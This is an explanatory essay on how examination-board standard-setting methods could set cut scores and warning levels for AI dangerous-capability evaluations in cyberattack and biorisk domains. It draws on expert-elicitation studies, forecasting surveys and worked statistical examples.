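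A fixed criterion can also distinguish models that are all better than people. Suppose a procedure works only if all 100 of its steps go right. Experts get each step right 95% of the time, one model 99% and another 99.9%. If errors are independent and nobody can correct them, the experts complete the procedure 0.6% of the time. Both models do far better than that, but the first completes it 37% of the time and the second 90%.

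## How could a standard-setting panel work for an AI evaluation?

Nobody appears to have published a cut score that a panel set for a dangerous capability evaluation using the Angoff method, the Bookmark method or anything similar. Existing work on standard setting with AI covers other kinds of test. Kassab and colleagues used language models as judges for a medical school's examination, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) draws on Angoff for tests of how well people work with AI. The closest work on dangerous capabilities comes from risk analysts, who have asked experts what a benchmark score implies about the chance of an attack.

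### From benchmark scores to the chance of an attack

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, tried this with Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) picked five puzzles and ranked them by how long the fastest human team took to solve each. They told cybersecurity experts about a criminal group that was trying to get malware into a large company and would succeed 25% of the time without AI. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if it had a model that could solve that puzzle but nothing harder.

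This is close to the Bookmark method. The experts also work through tasks in order of difficulty, but they give a probability for each task instead of marking one place in a booklet.

The researchers invited 20 experts and got answers from five on the three hardest puzzles. The experts worked in two separate groups and had 15 minutes per puzzle to read about it, make an estimate, discuss it and revise. The table gives each group's average final estimate.

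| Fastest human team's time | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

If a developer wanted to act once the criminals' chance of success reached 50%, Group A would set the cut at the fourth puzzle. Group B would set no cut, because it estimated the chance at only 38% even with a model that solved the hardest puzzle.

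Both groups had the same information but interpreted it differently. Group A thought many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought the puzzles were isolated problems and real malware development is much messier. One member of Group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think less about a puzzle's difficulty and more about whether it resembled a real network.

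On the hardest puzzle, applying the simple formula for the standard error to the five individual estimates gives 8.3 percentage points. After the discussions, though, there were arguably only two independent opinions, one from each group. Treating the two groups as replicate panels gives a standard error of 16.8 points.

SaferAI followed this pilot with a larger study of ransomware. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 experts, and nine took part. In two rounds, these nine estimated quantities such as the number of attackers, the chance that each step succeeds and the damage per attack, at five levels of AI capability. A full set was 50 estimates per person, each with a range and a reason.

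The experts disagreed much more about amounts, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. One gave a figure a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently having ignored the baseline. Another gave the same answer at every level of capability. For now, Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions.

Language models could make such panels much cheaper. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) gave the pilot's questions to panels of five simulated experts, each with a different invented background. The panel using OpenAI's GPT-5.1 differed from Group A by 5.0 points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. But the panel using Claude Opus 4.1 differed from Group A by 12.8 points. The GPT-5.1 panel's closeness to Group A is also weak evidence that its answers were right, because the two human groups disagreed.

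The AI panels were more clearly useful for finding badly worded questions. In the ransomware study, their estimates of the ransom were far below the human ones. Their written reasoning showed that most had multiplied the typical payment by the 30% chance that a victim pays, when the question was about the size of a payment that had been made. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human median. An organiser could test questions this way before taking up experts' time.

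### Forecasts that met a result

Estimates of catastrophic risk are very hard to check, but researchers have checked some of the beliefs behind them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants thought this wouldn't happen until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025.

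In another survey, experts made the opposite mistake. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of Hong's laboratory trial before they were known. The group included virologists, biosecurity experts and *superforecasters*, who have a record of accurate predictions on many subjects.

| Median prediction of how many novices would finish | Without AI | With AI |
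|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' predictions fell between those of the other two groups. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, so this is only tentative evidence that forecasters are better at such predictions than specialists. Still, the virologists may have forgotten how hard laboratory work is for a beginner, much as an Angoff panellist can picture a typical candidate instead of a borderline one.

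Together, the surveys suggest that experts underestimated how soon models would do well on written tests and overestimated how much models would help novices in the laboratory. A panel that relied on the same intuitions to decide which written score was dangerous might set the cut score too low. Organisers could reduce this problem by showing panellists the results of real trials between rounds, as examination boards do with candidates' results. Of the 65 forecasters in the second survey who responded again after learning the trial's result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it.

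Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, works out what a trial result would mean for society. If AI enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza, and could also help plan an attack, Righetti estimates that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The 90% interval for the higher figure runs from 0.15% to 13%. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the analysis, and their median estimate was 0.6%, though they had presumably seen Righetti's number first.

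The risk is very uncertain, but "an extra 10% of science graduates" is still a good description of a borderline case because a trial could test it.

### What a panel could borrow from examination boards

A panel for an AI evaluation should begin by agreeing on a description like Righetti's. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) argue that experts should settle what counts as crossing a threshold while designing the evaluation. A dispute at that stage is much less harmful than one that starts after a model has produced a worrying result.

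The description should also cover how people will use the model. In SaferAI's pilot, the experts asked whether the model could solve a puzzle once or consistently, how many attempts it had, how good the criminals were at using AI, and how well defended the company was. Some answered with different assumptions, so they disagreed partly because they had interpreted the question differently.

Organisers can then train panellists on practice questions and check that they are paying attention. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one way to check attention. The researchers asked a cybersecurity expert to review twelve probabilities, after secretly replacing three of them and their supporting reasons with false ones. The expert objected to all three.

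Several other practices transfer with little change. Organisers can record both rounds of ratings and leave the final decision to a separate body. They can also run two panels that don't talk to each other and report the difference between their results.

The panel would not need to meet for each new model, because a cut score is set for a test and applies to every model tested. This matters because the industry releases new models every few months, and a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and then revise, typically takes three to four months, according to Lorenz and Fritz. The panel could meet before any model comes close to the threshold, and its cut score would remain usable until the test saturated or the threat changed.

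### How models differ from examination candidates

The borderline candidate is the hardest concept to transfer to AI evaluation. A nursing examiner has met many nurses who were only just competent, but there are few leading AI models at any time, and a new one may jump from well below a threshold to well above it. There are too few models to use the contrasting groups method, which ideally needs 100 candidates on each side of the threshold.

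One way round this is to make people the borderline case, as Righetti's description does, and ask how good a model would have to be to help them that much. Evaluators could also create weaker "candidates" by running one model with different time limits, tools and computing budgets. Panellists would sort samples of the resulting work without knowing the scores, as in the Body of Work method. This would let them judge real performances, though a strong model with restricted resources may fail differently from a weak one.

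Models also have uneven skills. A panellist can usually assume that a student who can solve a hard algebra problem can solve an easier one. SaferAI's method makes the same assumption about models and hacking tasks. The assumption is fairly safe on Cybench, because models rarely fail puzzles that people solve quickly if they can solve ones that take people longer. But experts pointed out that some puzzles take people a long time because they are tedious, which may not make them hard for a model.

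Models with the same overall score can therefore differ in how dangerous they are. Suppose two models both score 60% on a test with equal numbers of design and troubleshooting questions. One gets 60% on each kind, and the other gets 100% on design and 20% on troubleshooting. If an attacker needs one correct answer of each kind, the first model provides both 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6) and the second only 20%. A panel can account for this by rating groups of questions that correspond to steps in the dangerous process, and setting a minimum score for each step an attacker can't skip.

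How evaluators prompt and equip a model also affects its score, far more than the examination room affects a nurse's. Cybench tested eight models without guidance, and none solved a puzzle that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. The UK's AI Security Institute put its own software around five models, including some of the same ones, and all five could reliably solve at least 11 of the 14 puzzles that had taken people up to 32 minutes. A panel should therefore specify the tools, budget and number of attempts that its cut score assumes.

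A panel also can't check its cut score against later outcomes, as a medical board can by following the doctors it licensed. *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (Sarmah, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes several statistical ways to set a threshold for scores meant to detect made-up answers. For example, a company can choose the threshold that gives a 5% false positive rate. But these methods need cases whose correct classification is already known, and the paper uses a dataset of about 15,000 of them. There is no collection of models already known to be over or under a bioweapons threshold.

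Waiting for evidence wouldn't help much either. If the annual risk of an epidemic is 0.3%, the chance of ten years without one is 97%. If the risk is five times as high, the chance is still 86%, so ten years without an epidemic would barely distinguish the two risks. The best available check is probably an uplift trial with a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task.

Suitable panellists are also scarce. Only about a fifth of the experts SaferAI approached for its ransomware study took part. Many people who understand both AI and weapons work for developers, advise them or hope to, while others may know about state weapons programmes but not be free to discuss them. A panel should disclose these connections and could exclude anyone with a stake in a model close to the cut score. It might recruit some superforecasters, since they did relatively well at predicting the result of Hong's trial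 and don't have to be specialists.

### When the two errors are not equally bad

A cut score is the panel's best estimate of where the threshold lies on the test. Acting at that score would be right only if false positives and false negatives were equally harmful.

The rule from the contrasting groups method, which balances the expected harm of the two mistakes, works here too. If *p* is the probability that a model is over the threshold, adding safeguards is better when:

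*p* > cost of a false positive ÷ (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

If a false negative is 19 times as bad as a false positive, the developer should act when *p* is above 1 ÷ (1 + 19), or 5%.

A false negative does only the harm that safeguards would have prevented, minus the burden the safeguards would have imposed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert thought the annual risk of an epidemic would be 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, but 0.4% if there were also protections against misuse of the models and compulsory screening of DNA orders. The harm at stake in deciding whether to adopt these measures is therefore 0.85 percentage points of risk. A developer acting alone couldn't remove all of that risk because it can't make screening compulsory.

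### From panel ratings to an action point

Suppose a panel is setting a standard for a test of 100 laboratory troubleshooting questions. The borderline case is a model that would raise the share of science graduates who could complete a harmless stand-in for a dangerous procedure from 5% to 15%.

The organisers divide the questions into five groups of 20, one for each step of the procedure. Panellists estimate what percentage of each group the borderline model would answer correctly. The first panellist's estimates are 85, 70, 65, 50 and 40, which average 62. Ten panellists do this in two separate panels.

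| | Panellists' cut scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Panel 1 | 62, 55, 70, 58, 65 | 62 |
| Panel 2 | 50, 57, 63, 48, 52 | 54 |
| Both panels | | **58** |

The cut score is 58. Its standard error is 4 points, which is half the difference between the two panels' cut scores. The simple formula for ten independent judges would give only 2.2 points.

The model's score is uncertain too. If its standard error is 3 points, the standard error of the gap between the score and the cut is √(4² + 3²) = 5 points. If this error follows a bell curve and the evaluators have no other evidence about the model, a model that scores 58 has a 50% chance of being over the threshold. The chance falls to 5% at a score of 49.8, which is 1.645 standard errors lower (58 − 1.645 × 5). The developer should therefore act on any score of 50 or more.

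| Cost of a false negative compared with a false positive | Act when the probability is above | Action point |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 58.0 |
| 4 times | 20% | 53.8 |
| 19 times | 5% | 49.8 |
| 99 times | 1% | 46.4 |

People will disagree about how much worse a false negative is than a false positive, but this has little effect on the action point. Someone who thinks a false negative is 99 times as bad would act only 3.4 points earlier than someone who thinks it is 19 times as bad, which is less than the difference between the two panels.

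Other evidence can change the decision. A model that scores 50 has about a 5.5% chance of being over the threshold. If it then does badly in an uplift trial, and that result is three times as likely for a model under the threshold as for one over it, the chance falls to about 1.9% and the developer need not act. But if the evaluators believe an attacker with better software would raise the model's score by 6 points, they should add 6 points before comparing the score with the action point.

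### Intermediate warning levels

Some thresholds describe the end of a long process, such as developing a novel weapon from design to release. Nobody could ethically test whether a model can help with all of it, so evaluators test parts. A developer can then point to any part that was untested, or that the model did badly, and conclude that the model hasn't crossed the threshold. The developer may do this in good faith and be right each time, but the evidence will rarely be strong enough to show that a model has crossed the threshold.

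One proposal is to keep these thresholds and add warning levels below them, based on results that evaluators can obtain. A warning level might be the point at which novices finish one difficult step in half the usual time, or at which experts have to correct fewer than a certain number of mistakes in a model's plan. Developers already act on partial evidence at their own discretion, as Anthropic did in 2025 when it applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 without being sure the model had crossed the threshold. Under the proposal, the developer would commit in advance to a response at each warning level, which would make such decisions predictable.

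A panel could set these levels in the same meeting as the main cut score because, as Ricker points out, the Angoff method can produce several cut scores for one test. The levels should also depend on what each response costs. Suppose full safeguards cost 1 unit and would prevent 20 units of harm if the model is over the threshold. A false negative is then 19 times as bad as a false positive. Lighter measures, such as closer monitoring and more testing, might cost 0.1 units and prevent half the harm.

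- The light measures are worthwhile when *p* × 10 is more than 0.1, so when *p* is above 1%. On the invented test, that means a score of 47 or more.
- Moving from light measures to full safeguards costs another 0.9 units and prevents another 10 units of harm, so it is worthwhile when *p* is above 9%. That means a score of 52 or more.

The developer now takes light measures at 47 instead of waiting until 50 to act, but it introduces full safeguards slightly later, at 52. That delay is reasonable only if the light measures prevent half the harm. A developer that overestimated them could use a warning level as an excuse to delay full safeguards that are already needed.

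Warning levels also need definite consequences, which Anthropic's cut-off for critical failures lacked. If there are too many levels, models will pass one every few months and people may stop paying attention. Two or three levels, each with a different response, are probably better than many.

### Would a panel give false precision?

A cut score of 58 sounds more exact than "significant help", although both come from people's opinions. Readers may remember the number and forget its margin of error, and a company could use the panel's authority to defend a release that the evidence doesn't support. Discussion can make this worse by narrowing the spread of panellists' estimates without making them more accurate. Lorenz and Fritz found a similar problem with AI panels, where the spread of answers after discussion was a poor guide to how uncertain the estimates were.

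In the invented case, underestimating the standard error would lead to false negatives. If the organisers had used the simple formula's figure of 2.2 points instead of 4, the action point would have been about 52, and a model that scored 50 would have gone ahead without safeguards. When a false negative is the worse mistake, underestimating the error always moves the action point closer to the cut score.

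Leaving the judgment informal doesn't remove the uncertainty, though. By asking two groups, SaferAI found that equally qualified experts could differ by 34 points about the same puzzle. A developer that asked only Group B could have reported that its experts largely agreed. Righetti cites specialists in terrorism risk who prefer "semi-quantitative" analysis, which combines numbers with a discussion of what they leave out. A panel could do this by publishing its range, its first-round ratings and the main reasons for disagreement next to the cut score.

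Sometimes the panels won't be able to set a useful cut score. If the two panels in the invented case had been 34 points apart, the standard error would have been 17 and the action point about 30. Nearly every recent model might score above that, so the developer could no longer use the test to decide which models needed safeguards. The organisers would then have to find out why the panels disagreed, and probably replace the test with something closer to the real task.
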